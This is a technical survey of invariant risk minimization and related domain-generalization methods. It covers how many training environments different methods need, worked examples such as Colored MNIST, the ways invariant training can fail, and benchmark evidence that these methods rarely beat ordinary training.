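For each training example, Fishr computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each of the model's weights would change the error. It then penalizes differences between environments in the variance of these gradients. Ramé and colleagues show that this also tends to equalize the risks, so Fishr probably shares V-REx's difficulty with unequal noise. On Colored MNIST, using settings that others had tuned for IRM, they measured test accuracies of 71.2% for Fishr, 67.2% for V-REx and 65.6% for IRM.

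### When matching feature distributions is the wrong invariance

An older approach trains a representation whose features have the same distribution in every environment. It suits problems where only the style of the input changes. For example, if one environment has photographs of dogs and horses and another has drawings of them in the same proportions, features that ignore style should have the same distribution in both.

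The approach goes wrong if the causes themselves become more or less common. A wet season has more rain than a dry one, so a representation that reports rainfall correctly cannot have the same distribution in both. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, half the cases in one environment are positive and 90% in the other. If the features have the same distribution in both, the classifier must predict "positive" equally often in both. A classifier that says "positive" half the time can be right in at most 60% of cases in the second environment, even if it could have been perfect without the matching. (Arjovsky and colleagues give the limit as 20%, which seems to be a slip.)

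Matching can also fail to remove a spurious feature. About half the digits in Colored MNIST are red in every environment, so colour already has the same distribution everywhere. Its relation to the label changes, but this kind of matching ignores that. CORAL, which matches the covariances of features, scored 58.6% on a version of Colored MNIST in Ramé and colleagues' comparison, barely above ERM's 57.8%. On average across the seven datasets in that comparison, CORAL did slightly better than ERM, probably because the real datasets differ mainly in style.

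One can instead match the distribution of features within each class across environments. In principle, this would solve Colored MNIST, where each class contains the same mix of digits in every environment. But if one environment had more 1s among its low digits and another had more 4s, even a representation that captured shape perfectly would have different distributions within that class. It would still satisfy IRM's condition, because the probability of the label given the shape would be the same in both environments.

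### Reformulations from 2025 and 2026

Yoshida and Slavakis prove that, under a smoothness condition, a low training error forces the IRMv1 penalty to be small as well. If the training environments are similar and a large network fits them well by using a spurious feature, the penalty therefore does little to discourage it. To address this, they borrow from risk extrapolation. They compute a version of the penalty for each environment and combine these with weights that may be negative, which imitates environments more extreme than the real ones. They report better accuracy than earlier IRM variants on synthetic data and four image datasets. However, their method can only exaggerate differences that already exist between the training environments.

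Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, learn λ during training. One set of parameters adjusts the features to reduce the sum of error and penalty, while another adjusts λ to maximize the penalty. In most of their experiments, the method did better than its predecessor, which used a fixed λ.

Other work extends invariance to models that generate outcomes or text. *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (2026) adds an invariance penalty to a model that generates outcomes under hypothetical interventions. Lopez-Paz proposes treating the context of a question to a language model as its environment. For example, the model would answer a medical question as a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist, then extract what the answers have in common. Lopez-Paz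 argues that this could work better than IRM did on classifiers, because a written answer can reveal the reasoning behind it, while a label carries only a few bits of information. Lopez-Paz reports no experiments and acknowledges that changing the context cannot expose an error that runs through all of the model's training data.

### Choosing λ and a validation environment

The Colored MNIST result depended on carefully chosen settings. Arjovsky and colleagues chose them by a random search over 50 trials, which produced a penalty weight λ of about 91,257. They kept the weight low for the first 190 passes through the data and then raised it to this value. The delay gives the network time to learn useful features before the penalty begins to discard some of them.

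The usual way to choose a setting such as λ is to hold back some of the training data and keep the value that gives the best accuracy on it. This defeats the purpose of IRM, because colour also predicts the label better than shape in the held-back data. Ramé and colleagues report the effect on the version of Colored MNIST in DomainBed, a suite of benchmarks with its own network and settings. IRM scored 67.7% when data from the test environment guided the choice and 52.0% when only data from the training environments did. ERM scored 57.8% and 51.5%, so almost all of IRM's advantage depended on access to the test environment.

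Researchers disagree about whether it is fair to tune a model on data from the test environment. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* calls this inappropriate, since the aim is to handle unknown environments, and notes that some of its own Colored MNIST results came from tuning on the test set. Ramé and colleagues reply that a sensible user would label a few examples from the new setting before relying on a model there. That is good advice for someone who knows where the model will be used, but a score obtained this way is weak evidence of how the model will perform in environments nobody has sampled.

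A compromise is to reserve a whole environment for validation, as Arjovsky and colleagues did in their synthetic tests, but it must differ enough from the others. Suppose we train on the environment where colour is wrong 20% of the time and validate on the one where it is wrong 10% of the time. A colour rule scores 90% in validation and a perfect shape rule 75%, so we would choose the colour rule. Validation favours the shape rule only if colour is wrong more than 25% of the time in the reserved environment.

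## Counting the environments that learned features need

In Example 1, which had only one spurious feature, IRM needed just two environments to discard the gauge. When there are several spurious features, a learned representation can combine them, and the combination may look stable even though every feature in it changes between environments. Each new environment can rule out some of these combinations. How many environments it takes to rule them all out depends on what the method compares and how the environments differ.

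### A combination that looks stable

Suppose someone trains a linear classifier to tell cows from camels using three measurements of each picture: the animal's shape, the greenness of the ground and the brightness of the sky. The label is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and both are equally common. Each measurement equals some strength times the label, plus independent noise of variance 1. The strengths differ between environments:

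| Environment | Shape | Greenness | Brightness | Greenness + brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Greenness and brightness are both spurious, but their sum has the same relation to the label in A and B. If these are the only training environments, a representation that outputs shape and this sum satisfies IRM's constraint. Shape alone gives 84% accuracy, the sum alone 98%, and both together 99%, so IRM selects both. ERM would learn the same classifier from the pooled data. In a new environment that reverses the backgrounds (strengths −2 and −1), this classifier's accuracy falls to 7%, while shape alone still gives 84%.

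Environment C solves the problem, because the sum has a strength of 4 there, and no other combination of greenness and brightness has the same strength in all three environments.

The general argument counts equations and unknowns. Suppose there are d_s spurious features, with strengths μ₁, μ₂ and so on and a common noise variance σ², all of which may differ between environments. Give the features weights q₁, q₂ and so on. The best classifier uses the resulting combination in the same way everywhere if, after rescaling the weights, every environment satisfies

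q₁μ₁ + q₂μ₂ + … = σ²

Each environment adds one equation in the d_s unknown weights. If there are at least as many unknowns as equations, and the lists of strengths are linearly independent, a solution exists, so a spurious combination survives.

### The threshold for IRM

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, turn this count into an exact threshold. They assume two classes, normally distributed features, an input that is a linear mixture of those features, a linear representation and unlimited data from each environment. Barring exact coincidences, IRM's solution is the best predictor that uses only invariant features if and only if there are more than d_s environments, where d_s is the number of spurious features. If the number of environments E is at most d_s, some representation satisfies IRM's constraint while keeping d_s + 1 − E spurious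 dimensions, and it has a lower error than the invariant predictor. With 90 spurious features and 20 environments, it keeps 71 spurious dimensions.

The surviving combinations can carry more information than the invariant features do. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor using only spurious features can satisfy the constraint and still beat the invariant predictor in training. This happens in every environment where the surviving combination has a higher ratio of strength to noise than the invariant features, provided the classes are not too unbalanced. In the example with A and B, the ratios are 2.1 for the sum and 1 for shape. In the small cases they plotted, this kept happening until the number of environments was roughly the number of spurious features minus the number of invariant ones. They expect complex data to have far more spurious features than environments, so failure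 would be normal. They also show that the threshold does not carry over to nonlinear representations.

IRM does not show when several solutions satisfy its constraint, but a method that computes probabilities can. In simulated examples from *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), two sets of measured features were invariant across two environments, and the computed probabilities peaked at each set. Adding a third environment left only one invariant set.

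### A bound with weaker assumptions

Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved a bound for regression that needs neither normal distributions nor a causal graph. They assume that the response is a linear function of some hidden features plus noise that is independent of them, and that the input is a linear mixture from which one can recover those features. Let d be the dimension of the input and r the rank of the representation, which is the number of independent features it outputs. If a representation of rank r gives an invariant predictor in more than

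d − r + d/r

training environments, the predictor is invariant in every environment. For d = 100, that means more than 100 environments if r = 10 and more than 52 if r = 50. A representation that keeps more features needs fewer environments, because requiring the same best predictor on top of many features is a stricter test.

The formula also comes from counting. Each environment gives a list of d covariances between the inputs and the prediction error. The predictor is optimal for its features only if each feature is uncorrelated with the error, which confines this list to a space of d − r dimensions. The lists from the first d − r environments always fit in some space of that size. Each further list must satisfy r equations to fit in the same space. A wrong predictor has d adjustable coefficients, so about d/r further environments give as many equations as there are coefficients.

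The environments must also be in "linear general position", which means that the lists for any wrong predictor span more than d − r dimensions. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that almost all sets with the required number of environments meet this condition. Two random halves of one data set don't meet it, because they have the same distribution.

Rosenfeld and colleagues object that the theorem does not establish what rank IRM's solution will have, and that the bound grows with the dimension of the input even if only a few features generate it. A photograph, for instance, may have a million pixels but far fewer underlying features. Arjovsky and colleagues themselves call the bound pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments. Colored MNIST, for example, has one spurious feature, colour, so two environments would exceed Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold if it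 applied to neural networks.

### Matching covariances in stages

IRM compares only the best predictor in each environment. A method that also compares other quantities can work with fewer environments, as long as those quantities are stable across environments for the invariant features.

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, compare the covariances of features within each class. They assume that the invariant features have the same mean and covariance within a class in every environment. The covariances of the spurious features may be almost anything, but each environment adds its own independent random component to them, which makes accidental matches unlikely. The algorithm works in rounds:

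1. Divide the environments into groups.
2. Using the first group, find the largest set of feature directions whose covariances within each class are the same in every environment of the group. Discard the other directions.
3. Repeat with the next group, searching only among the directions that remain, until the number left equals the number of invariant features, which the analyst must specify.
4. Train an ordinary classifier on those directions.

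Discarding many directions at once reduces the number of environments needed. Matching the covariances of m spurious directions imposes roughly m² equations per environment on about m·d_s unknowns, so ruling out every set of that size takes roughly d_s/m environments. Ruling out a single spurious direction could take about d_s environments, but ruling out any set of d_s/2 directions takes only a few. Each round therefore at least halves the number of spurious directions, leaving a much smaller space to search in the next. Each round needs new environments because the surviving directions already match in the old ones.

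The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of d_s, and the number of environments needed per round is constant up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm then recovers exactly the invariant features with high probability. ERM and IRM do not benefit from the random covariances. Chen and colleagues prove that IRM can still accept a purely spurious feature when there are at most d_s environments. Under a further condition on its training accuracy, ERM does no better than chance in environments that reverse the spurious features.

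Chen and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with three invariant features, 32 spurious features and three to 15 environments. It was more accurate than ERM, IRM and CORAL. CORAL matches features in a single stage, while training the classifier. On images of digits with an added row of noise, the full algorithm would have discarded information about the label, so they tested a version of CORAL that matches features at several layers of a network. This version did better than matching only the last layer, but the advantage largely disappeared when the layers did not get narrower.

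The assumption about covariances is restrictive. As with the digits in Colored MNIST, the method could discard shape if the mix within a class differs between environments, for example if one country has more Jersey cows and another has more Highland cattle.

### Finding the spurious directions directly

*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) uses the same model as Rosenfeld and colleagues, but looks for the directions in which the environments differ instead of searching for a representation. Its first algorithm, ISR-Mean, computes the average input for one class in each environment. For cows, the averages in A and B are (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2). Their difference, (0, 1, −1), is one spurious direction. Adding C, whose average is (1, 2, 2), gives the second. Only shape has the same average in all three environments, so the classifier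 uses shape. Ordinary principal component analysis finds these directions even if the input mixes the features, with no risk that training settles on a poor solution.

ISR-Mean needs d_s + 1 environments, the same as IRM's threshold, because E averages have at most E − 1 independent differences. The second algorithm, ISR-Cov, needs only two. Within a class, the covariance of the input is a fixed contribution from the invariant features plus σ² times a fixed matrix for the spurious ones. Subtracting one environment's covariance from another's cancels the invariant part, so a single subtraction reveals every spurious direction. If the noise variance of greenness and brightness were 1 in A and 4 in B, subtracting A's covariance from B's would leave 0 for shape and 3 each for greenness and brightness.

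ISR-Cov works only if the noise of every spurious feature changes between environments. If only greenness became noisier, ISR-Cov would treat brightness as invariant. With limited data, a small change in variance is also hard to distinguish from sampling error, so Wang and colleagues combine the results from several pairs of environments. In simulations with five invariant and five spurious features, ISR-Mean matched the ideal predictor with six or more environments, and ISR-Cov matched it with two when the variances differed.

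They also applied both algorithms to the features of trained networks. On Waterbirds, which contains pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, ISR-Mean raised an ordinary network's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background from 62.9% to 76.1%, and ISR-Cov raised it to 82.5%. However, the two environments were the two types of background, so someone had already identified the spurious feature. The changes were mostly small for networks that used the background labels during training.

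More classes can also replace environments, because each class supplies its own average. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) shows that with c classes, d_s/c + 1 environments are enough (rounding d_s/c up), provided the averages vary independently. The two-class model of Rosenfeld and colleagues doesn't get this benefit because the second class's average is the negative of the first's.

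### Diversity and direction

All these counts depend on each environment adding new information. Suppose we replace C with an environment D in which greenness has strength 0 and brightness has strength 3. D is further from A and B than C is, but the sum still has a strength of 3. No number of environments with that sum would rule out the same spurious combination.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, express this with two measures of diversity. The first is the separation parameter γ. Each spurious feature has an average given the invariant features, and its gap is the difference between the highest and lowest values of that average across environments. γ is the root mean square of the largest gap among the features. In a regression model where each spurious feature is a strength times the response plus noise, γ is proportional to the largest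 difference in any one strength. With suitable scaling, γ is 1 for A, B and C and 2 for A, B and D, although only A, B and C rule out the sum.

The second measure detects the problem. Let μₑ be the vector of strengths in environment e, and add up over all pairs of environments

F = Σ (μₑ − μ_f)(μₑ − μ_f)ᵀ

The smallest eigenvalue of F is the total squared shift in the direction that shifts least. It is 1 for A, B and C, and 0 for A, B and D. If F has full rank, every spurious direction shifts, and the invariant features are identifiable, barring exact coincidences. With k invariant dimensions out of d, full rank requires at least d − k + 1 environments, which again matches IRM's threshold. Full rank is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer environments may be enough if the spurious features vary in a more structured way. But if the strengths are the same in every environment, no amount of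 data will identify the invariant features.

Diversity also determines how much data each environment must supply. When the smallest eigenvalue of F is at least a fixed fraction of γ², the critical sample size per environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (E·γ²)

The numerator is the number of free parameters in the choice of a k-dimensional space. Well below the critical size, no method can reliably find the invariant features. Well above it, the best method's squared error is inversely proportional to γ² and to the total sample size. Halving γ therefore quadruples the data needed. Doubling the number of environments without changing γ halves the data needed from each environment but leaves the total the same.

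In simulations with linear data, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features that Zhou and colleagues recovered from 20% to 100%. The evidence from images is weaker. On Colored MNIST with 2,000 training images, raising γ from 0 to 0.8 increased IRM's worst-group accuracy from 61% to 84%, but it also increased ERM's from 54% to 76%. IRM's lead grew only from 7 to 8 points, and IRM led even at γ = 0, where comparing the environments should not help. Something other than invariance probably explains part of that lead.

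### When the data suffice but the search is too slow

As with measured variables, diverse environments and ample data do not guarantee a fast algorithm. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with only two environments and a single invariant feature, which is a combination of a few of the many inputs. They assume that exhaustive search can find this combination from a moderate amount of data but that no polynomial-time algorithm can. They then add one spurious input whose strength differs between the environments. Comparing the environments exposes the added input but does not help find the hidden combination, so the problem remains as hard as it was without that input.

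This barrier depends on the assumption, which Zhou and colleagues motivate with work on finding a hidden cluster in a random network but do not derive from that problem. The difficulty also comes entirely from the prediction task, so the result doesn't show that seeking invariance makes a task harder. In their simulations, which did not use this construction, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer samples than the best fast method. When the spurious correlations vary visibly and the invariant ones do not, simple screening can be fast and accurate.

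### Estimating diversity before invariant training

Zhou and colleagues suggest checking diversity before using a method such as IRM:

1. Train an ordinary ERM model and take the features from the layer before its output. If the inputs are already meaningful variables, use those instead.
2. Compute each feature's correlation with the response in each environment.
3. Subtract each feature's lowest correlation from its highest, and take the median of these ranges over all features.
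4. If the median is small, look for more varied environments. If not, use the formula for the critical sample size to judge whether more data would help.

In Colored MNIST, the true shape category has a correlation of about 0.5 with the label in both training environments, while colour has correlations of about 0.6 and 0.8. The correlation therefore varies by 0 for shape and 0.2 for colour, and the median of these ranges is 0.1. On the features of real networks, the estimate was 0.12 in a low-diversity version of Colored MNIST and 0.45 in a high-diversity one. Zhou and colleagues give no universal cutoff, and the formula has an unknown constant, so the estimate and the formula are more useful for comparing data collection plans than for approving one.

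The median can miss a spurious feature if most features are stable. It can also be high when a combination remains fixed, as with A, B and D. It is also useful to compare the class averages, as ISR-Mean does, and count the directions in which they vary. Neither check can show whether a direction that has not varied is invariant or is spurious but not yet shifted by the environments. Telling these apart requires knowing how the environments arose, or a new environment.

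### Random environments and a weaker goal

The counts so far are for predictors that work however the spurious features shift. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, set a weaker goal. They assume that training and future environments are drawn at random from the same population, and that some classifier has a reasonably low error in all of them, say 25%. They then look for a classifier whose error is at most 30% in most new environments. Their method minimizes the highest error across the training environments and does not try to identify invariant features.

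The number of environments it needs depends mainly on the domain shattering dimension. A group of environments is shattered if, for every way of dividing it in two, some classifier in the class has an error below 25% in every environment of the first part and above 30% in every environment of the second. The dimension is the size of the largest shattered group. If all environments are similar enough, the dimension is 1. In general, it is at most proportional to V·log(1/α), where α is the gap between the two error rates (here 0.05) and V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of a class's flexibility. For linear classifiers with 100 inputs, V is 101, so the worst case is not obviously better than IRM's threshold. Dwork and colleagues give the more relevant guarantee for a hospital network whose future hospitals will resemble a random sample of present ones. Their guarantee does not cover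 kinds of environment that are missing from the population, such as one that reverses the backgrounds.

### The counts for one example

Suppose a 100-dimensional input mixes 10 invariant features with 90 spurious ones (d = 100, k = r = 10, d_s = 90), and each environment supplies unlimited data.

| Result | Environments | Main assumptions | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM, general bound | more than d − r + d/r | linear regression; linear general position; representation of rank r | 101 |
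| IRM, exact threshold | more than d_s | two classes; normal features; linear mixing; linearly independent strengths | 91 |
| Full-rank condition | at least d − k + 1 | linear regression with normal noise; shifts in every spurious direction | 91 |
| ISR-Mean | d_s + 1 | as for IRM's threshold, with averages that differ in every spurious direction | 91 |
| ISR with c classes | d_s/c + 1, rounding d_s/c up | class averages that vary independently | 10 for 10 classes |
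| Iterative feature matching | grows with log d_s | stable covariances for invariant features; randomly varying ones for spurious features | about 7 rounds, with several environments in each |
| ISR-Cov | 2 | one noise variance shared by all spurious features, which differs between the environments | 2 |

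## Recognizing when invariant training has failed

Invariant training can fail even with enough environments to identify the invariant features. A failed run often looks like a successful one, because the training error is low and the penalty is close to zero. But each kind of failure has its own cause, and most leave detectable signs.

### A penalty that accepts the wrong predictor

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces Colored MNIST to two bits. The response Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁ stands for the digit's shape and has the opposite sign to Y with probability α. X₂ stands for the digit's colour and has the opposite sign to Y with probability β. Only β differs between environments.

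Suppose α = 0.1 and the two training environments have β = 0.2 and β = 0.25. The best predictor that uses only shape is 0.8·X₁. Kamath and colleagues prove that with any two environments that differ in β, the full IRM constraint allows only this predictor and a constant prediction of zero.

IRMv1 relaxes the constraint and checks only whether multiplying every prediction by the same number would reduce the error. Let a be the prediction when shape and colour are both 1, and b the prediction when shape is 1 and colour is −1, with the signs reversed for the opposite inputs. The penalty is zero if

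(0.9 − 0.8β)·a² + (0.1 + 0.8β)·b² = (0.9 − β)·a + (β − 0.1)·b

Both sides change linearly with β, so a pair (a, b) that satisfies the equation for two values of β satisfies it for all of them. Collecting the terms that contain β gives 0.8·(a² − b²) = a − b, so either a = b or a + b = 1.25. If a = b, the solutions are 0 and 0.8, as intended. If a + b = 1.25, the solutions are a = 0.956 and b = 0.294, or the reverse. These extra solutions depend on colour, yet their penalty is zero in every environment, including one that reverses the colours, so adding more environments of this kind cannot remove them.

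With a very large λ, IRMv1 selects whichever solution has the lowest training error. If β averages less than about 0.28 in training, that solution is a = 0.956 and b = 0.294. The table compares average squared errors.

| Predictor | β = 0.2 (training) | β = 0.25 (training) | β = 0.9 (colour reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Shape only, 0.8·X₁ | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.76 |

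(Kamath and colleagues halve the squared error and report 0.28 for ERM in the last column, but their predictor gives 0.30. The ranking is the same either way.) IRMv1 does worse than ERM on the kind of shift it is meant to handle, and increasing λ makes it rely more on colour.

Accuracy does not reveal the problem, because the sign of every prediction in the table follows shape and is right 90% of the time. A better check is to compare the average response across environments for examples with the same prediction. Where the IRMv1 predictor outputs 0.294, the average response is 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other. Where the shape predictor outputs 0.8, the average is 0.8 in both. This check tests the full IRM condition and needs only the training environments. For a neural network, one would group similar outputs.

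V-REx would find the shape predictor here, because shape is equally noisy in every environment. It can fail when the noise differs between environments, so it is not a general remedy. According to Kamath and colleagues, finding a practical algorithm that allows nonlinear final predictors is an open problem.

They also trained networks on coloured digits with 100 random choices of settings. With the original Colored MNIST values, IRMv1 clearly beat ERM on the test environment. With the values in the table, the two did about equally well, and the network with the best training objective did no better than always predicting zero. The failure was clearer in networks that processed shape and colour separately.

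### Sampling noise and rival invariant predictors

A large λ can also make a model useless when data are limited. In another of Kamath and colleagues' examples, α is 0.25 and three environments have β = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. With exact probabilities, IRMv1 finds the shape predictor. They then changed the probabilities by up to half a percentage point, a normal sampling error with about 7,500 examples per environment. No useful predictor now satisfies all three equations exactly, and the solution abruptly becomes zero as λ grows. This failure is easy to spot because every prediction shrinks to the same value. The remedy is a smaller λ, or one that increases only as the dataset grows.

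A method can find a truly invariant predictor and still pick the wrong one. Kamath and colleagues construct two features that each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average response given either feature alone is 0.3 times that feature's value, but no predictor that uses both is invariant. The first feature is 0 in a third of cases everywhere. The second is rarely 0 in the training environments, so it predicts better there and IRM selects it. In an environment where it is almost always 0, it is almost useless for predicting the response. Across environments, its squared error ranges from 0.91 to 1.00, while the first feature's stays at 0.94. If an invariant predictor's error varies between training environments, it is therefore worth asking how large the error could become elsewhere.

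### A representation that works only near the training data

The penalty is an average over the training data, so it doesn't constrain what a network does with inputs very different from that data. Rosenfeld and colleagues turn this into a theorem about nonlinear representations. They keep their two-class model with normally distributed features, but now let the input be any invertible function of those features.

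Their proof places a ball around the average spurious features of each class in each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all the examples. It then constructs a representation that outputs only the invariant features inside the balls and all the features outside them, where the final predictor weights the features as ERM would.

With 90 spurious features of variance 1 and balls of radius √180 (about 13.4), at most one training example in 77,000 falls outside them. The penalty is negligible because it shrinks with the square of this share. But in an environment whose averages are far from all the training averages, nearly every example falls outside the balls, where the predictor is the same as ERM's. If that environment reverses the spurious features strongly enough, the error rate is about 97% or more.

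The theorem shows only that the objective doesn't rule out this representation, not that training would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that the objective may even favour it, since ERM's predictor has a lower error on the few examples outside the balls. They extend the result to alternatives such as V-REx. However, Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction needs environments that barely overlap. If the same kinds of input occur in several environments, a network has less opportunity to treat each environment as a special case.

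Each new environment constrains a nonlinear network only near that environment, whereas in the linear case it rules out some spurious combinations everywhere. Only a sufficiently different environment would expose the problem, because held-back examples from the training environments also fall inside the balls. Fitting a linear method such as ISR to the fixed features of a trained network probably reduces the risk, since a linear predictor cannot use different rules in different regions.

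### A penalty that vanishes through memorization

A large network can also make the penalty zero by memorizing its training labels. With squared error, the derivative in IRMv1's penalty is twice the average of (f − Y)·f, where f is the prediction. If f equals Y for every training example, the derivative is zero in every environment, whatever features the network uses for new pictures. With the usual classification losses, the derivative approaches zero as the network fits the labels with growing confidence. Memorization is the extreme case of Yoshida and Slavakis's result that a low training error forces the penalty to be small.

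Suppose a network memorizes the training digits in Colored MNIST but classifies new ones by colour, with outputs of 1 or −1. The derivative is 0 on the training digits. On held-out digits from the same environments it is 4β, where β is the fraction of digits whose colour indicates the wrong label, so it is 0.4 when β is 10% and 0.8 when β is 20%. This gap between training and held-out digits is one sign that invariant training has failed. Another is training accuracy near 100%, because the labels are too noisy for any rule based on shape and colour to reach it.

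Stopping training earlier, using a smaller network or collecting more data may help. Computing the penalty on examples left out of the error term may also help, but a network trained on that penalty for long enough can memorize those examples' labels too.

### Missing environment labels

Many datasets do not record which environment each example came from. In 2021, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel proposed inferring the environments. Their method trains an ordinary model, divides the examples into two groups to maximize that model's IRMv1 penalty, and then runs invariant training with the groups as environments.

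On Colored MNIST, the ordinary model relies on colour, so the method separates digits whose colour matches the label from digits whose colour does not. Only shape is equally reliable in both groups, at 75%, so invariant training keeps shape. If shape were instead right 90% of the time and colour 80%, the ordinary model would rely mainly on shape. The groups would then differ mainly in whether shape matched the label, and invariant training would tend to discard shape and keep colour.

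Lin and colleagues, who introduced a method called ZIN, proved in 2022 that in general no method can find the invariant features in data without environment labels unless it has extra information or makes extra assumptions. For example, suppose that in one world shape is wrong 15% of the time everywhere, while colour is wrong 10% of the time in half of the data and 20% in the other half. In a second world, shape and colour swap roles. Without environment labels, the two worlds produce the same data, in which each feature is wrong 15% of the time, independently of the other. The invariant feature is shape in the first world and colour in the second, so any method that picks one is wrong in one of the worlds.

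ZIN gets the missing information from an auxiliary variable, such as the date or location of a photograph. As Wang and colleagues describe it, ZIN learns a function that uses this variable to divide each example among a chosen number of environments. It trains the function to maximize the penalty while training the model's features to minimize the error and the penalty together. Like a variable used to split data for ICP, the auxiliary variable must add no information about the response once the invariant features are known. It must also track changes in the spurious features. If the analyst can measure the intended feature in a sample of examples, it is worth checking whether its relation to the response is the same in all the inferred environments.

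### The benchmark record

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed in 2020 to compare methods for generalizing to new environments on equal terms. It has seven image datasets, each divided into several environments. The experimenter trains on all but one of a dataset's environments, tests on the one left out, and repeats this with each environment left out in turn. Every method gets the same kind of network, the same number of randomly chosen settings to try, and the same rule for choosing among them.

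On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven classes of object, ERM scored 85.5% and IRM 83.5%. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, quote the overall finding that no method in DomainBed beat ERM by more than 1%. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports a similar gap on art, clip art, product pictures and real-world pictures, where ERM scored 60.6%, IRM 58.0% and V-REx 59.5%. CORAL did better than all three, at 62.4%.

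More recent results are similar. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that methods based on invariance still do not consistently beat ERM, while simply averaging a network's weights from different points in training beats it by a wide margin. They argue that forcing representations to match across environments can discard information that a new environment requires.

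Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine signals such as video and sound. They compared ERM with eight specialized methods, not including IRM, and concluded that the gains were marginal. That description fits the results on sentiment analysis, where the best method scored 66.6% and ERM 65.6%, better than those on diagnosing motor faults, where the scores were 78.2% and 69.9%. But the ranking changed from task to task, and one method that beat ERM by five points on kitchen videos scored slightly below it on motors.

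Zhu and colleagues attribute ERM's success to the choice of datasets. In the standard image benchmarks, a single classifier can do well in every environment, because a sketch of a dog and a photograph of a dog have the same label. They also study the opposite case, where annotators disagree about which sentences are offensive. The best label then depends on the annotator, and a predictor that ignores the annotator does worse than it could. Invariant training does not help either, because the mechanism that produces the label changes from one annotator to another.

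### Benchmarks that never reverse a correlation

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most benchmarks cannot reward invariance. On these benchmarks, models with higher accuracy in the training environments usually have higher accuracy in the test environment too, a pattern called accuracy on the line. If relying on spurious features lowered accuracy in the test environment, the models that exploited them best in training should do worse there. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line should disappear when those conditions hold. They found the pattern in most of the leading benchmarks they examined.

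*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, 2024), an earlier version of the argument, states that such a shift must reverse the spurious correlation or weaken it enough that it no longer favours the spurious rule. In a validation environment for Colored MNIST, for example, a slightly weaker correlation still favours the colour rule. According to *Spawrious* (2023), WILDS-FMOW lacks a reversal. Its mix of labels differs between African and other regions, but its test images just come from later years.

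Average scores can also hide a reversal. A colour rule's accuracy averages 60% over the three environments of Colored MNIST, even though it collapses in the reversed one. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) therefore looks at accuracy in the worst environment. The same can happen within one test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for subsets in which higher training accuracy goes with lower test accuracy. Some of these subsets made up more than half of the test set. A search like this will find some subsets by chance, but large subsets whose members have something in common are harder to explain that way.

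This is a good reply to anyone who takes DomainBed as proof that spurious features are harmless, but it isn't evidence that invariant training works. When *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added a spurious correlation to clinical data and flipped it in the test environment, other methods significantly beat ERM only when the correlation was extreme. In that case ERM did worse than chance, and the other methods still did much worse than a model trained without the added correlation.

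### Causal predictors on tabular data

Causal features are hard to identify in images but easier to identify in tables of named variables. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt studied 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with natural environments. They used existing research to classify the variables. In a diabetes task, for example, they classified education and former smoking as causal, obesity as arguably causal because diabetes treatment can also affect weight, and high blood pressure as an effect.

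In all 16 tasks, models with access to every variable had the best accuracy in both the training and the test environments, within the margin of error. Their accuracy generally dropped no more between environments than the causal models' accuracy did, and in seven tasks it dropped significantly less. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the most common label. Five tasks had variables that were clearly effects of the response, and adding these to the causal variables improved accuracy in the test environment in all five.

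Nastl and Hardt could run IRM, V-REx and three similar methods on eight tasks. None of the methods beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal variables on any of these tasks. ICP identified causes in only one of six tasks. Leaving out single variables or choosing 500 random subsets per task did not change the conclusion, except in a task on predicting whether pupils answer questions correctly. There, removing the skill that a question tests improved accuracy in the new environment, although the skill is almost certainly a cause.

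Nastl and Hardt stress that these results do not contradict the theory. Its guarantee covers only the worst case, and holds only if the analyst has all the causes and the response's mechanism does not change. The causal sets were deliberately strict, with five variables out of 7,491 in two hospital tasks, so they probably omitted real causes. Omitted causes are less of a concern with the broader sets, but those did no better than using every variable. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal variables gave the best accuracy in a new environment only after a strong shift.

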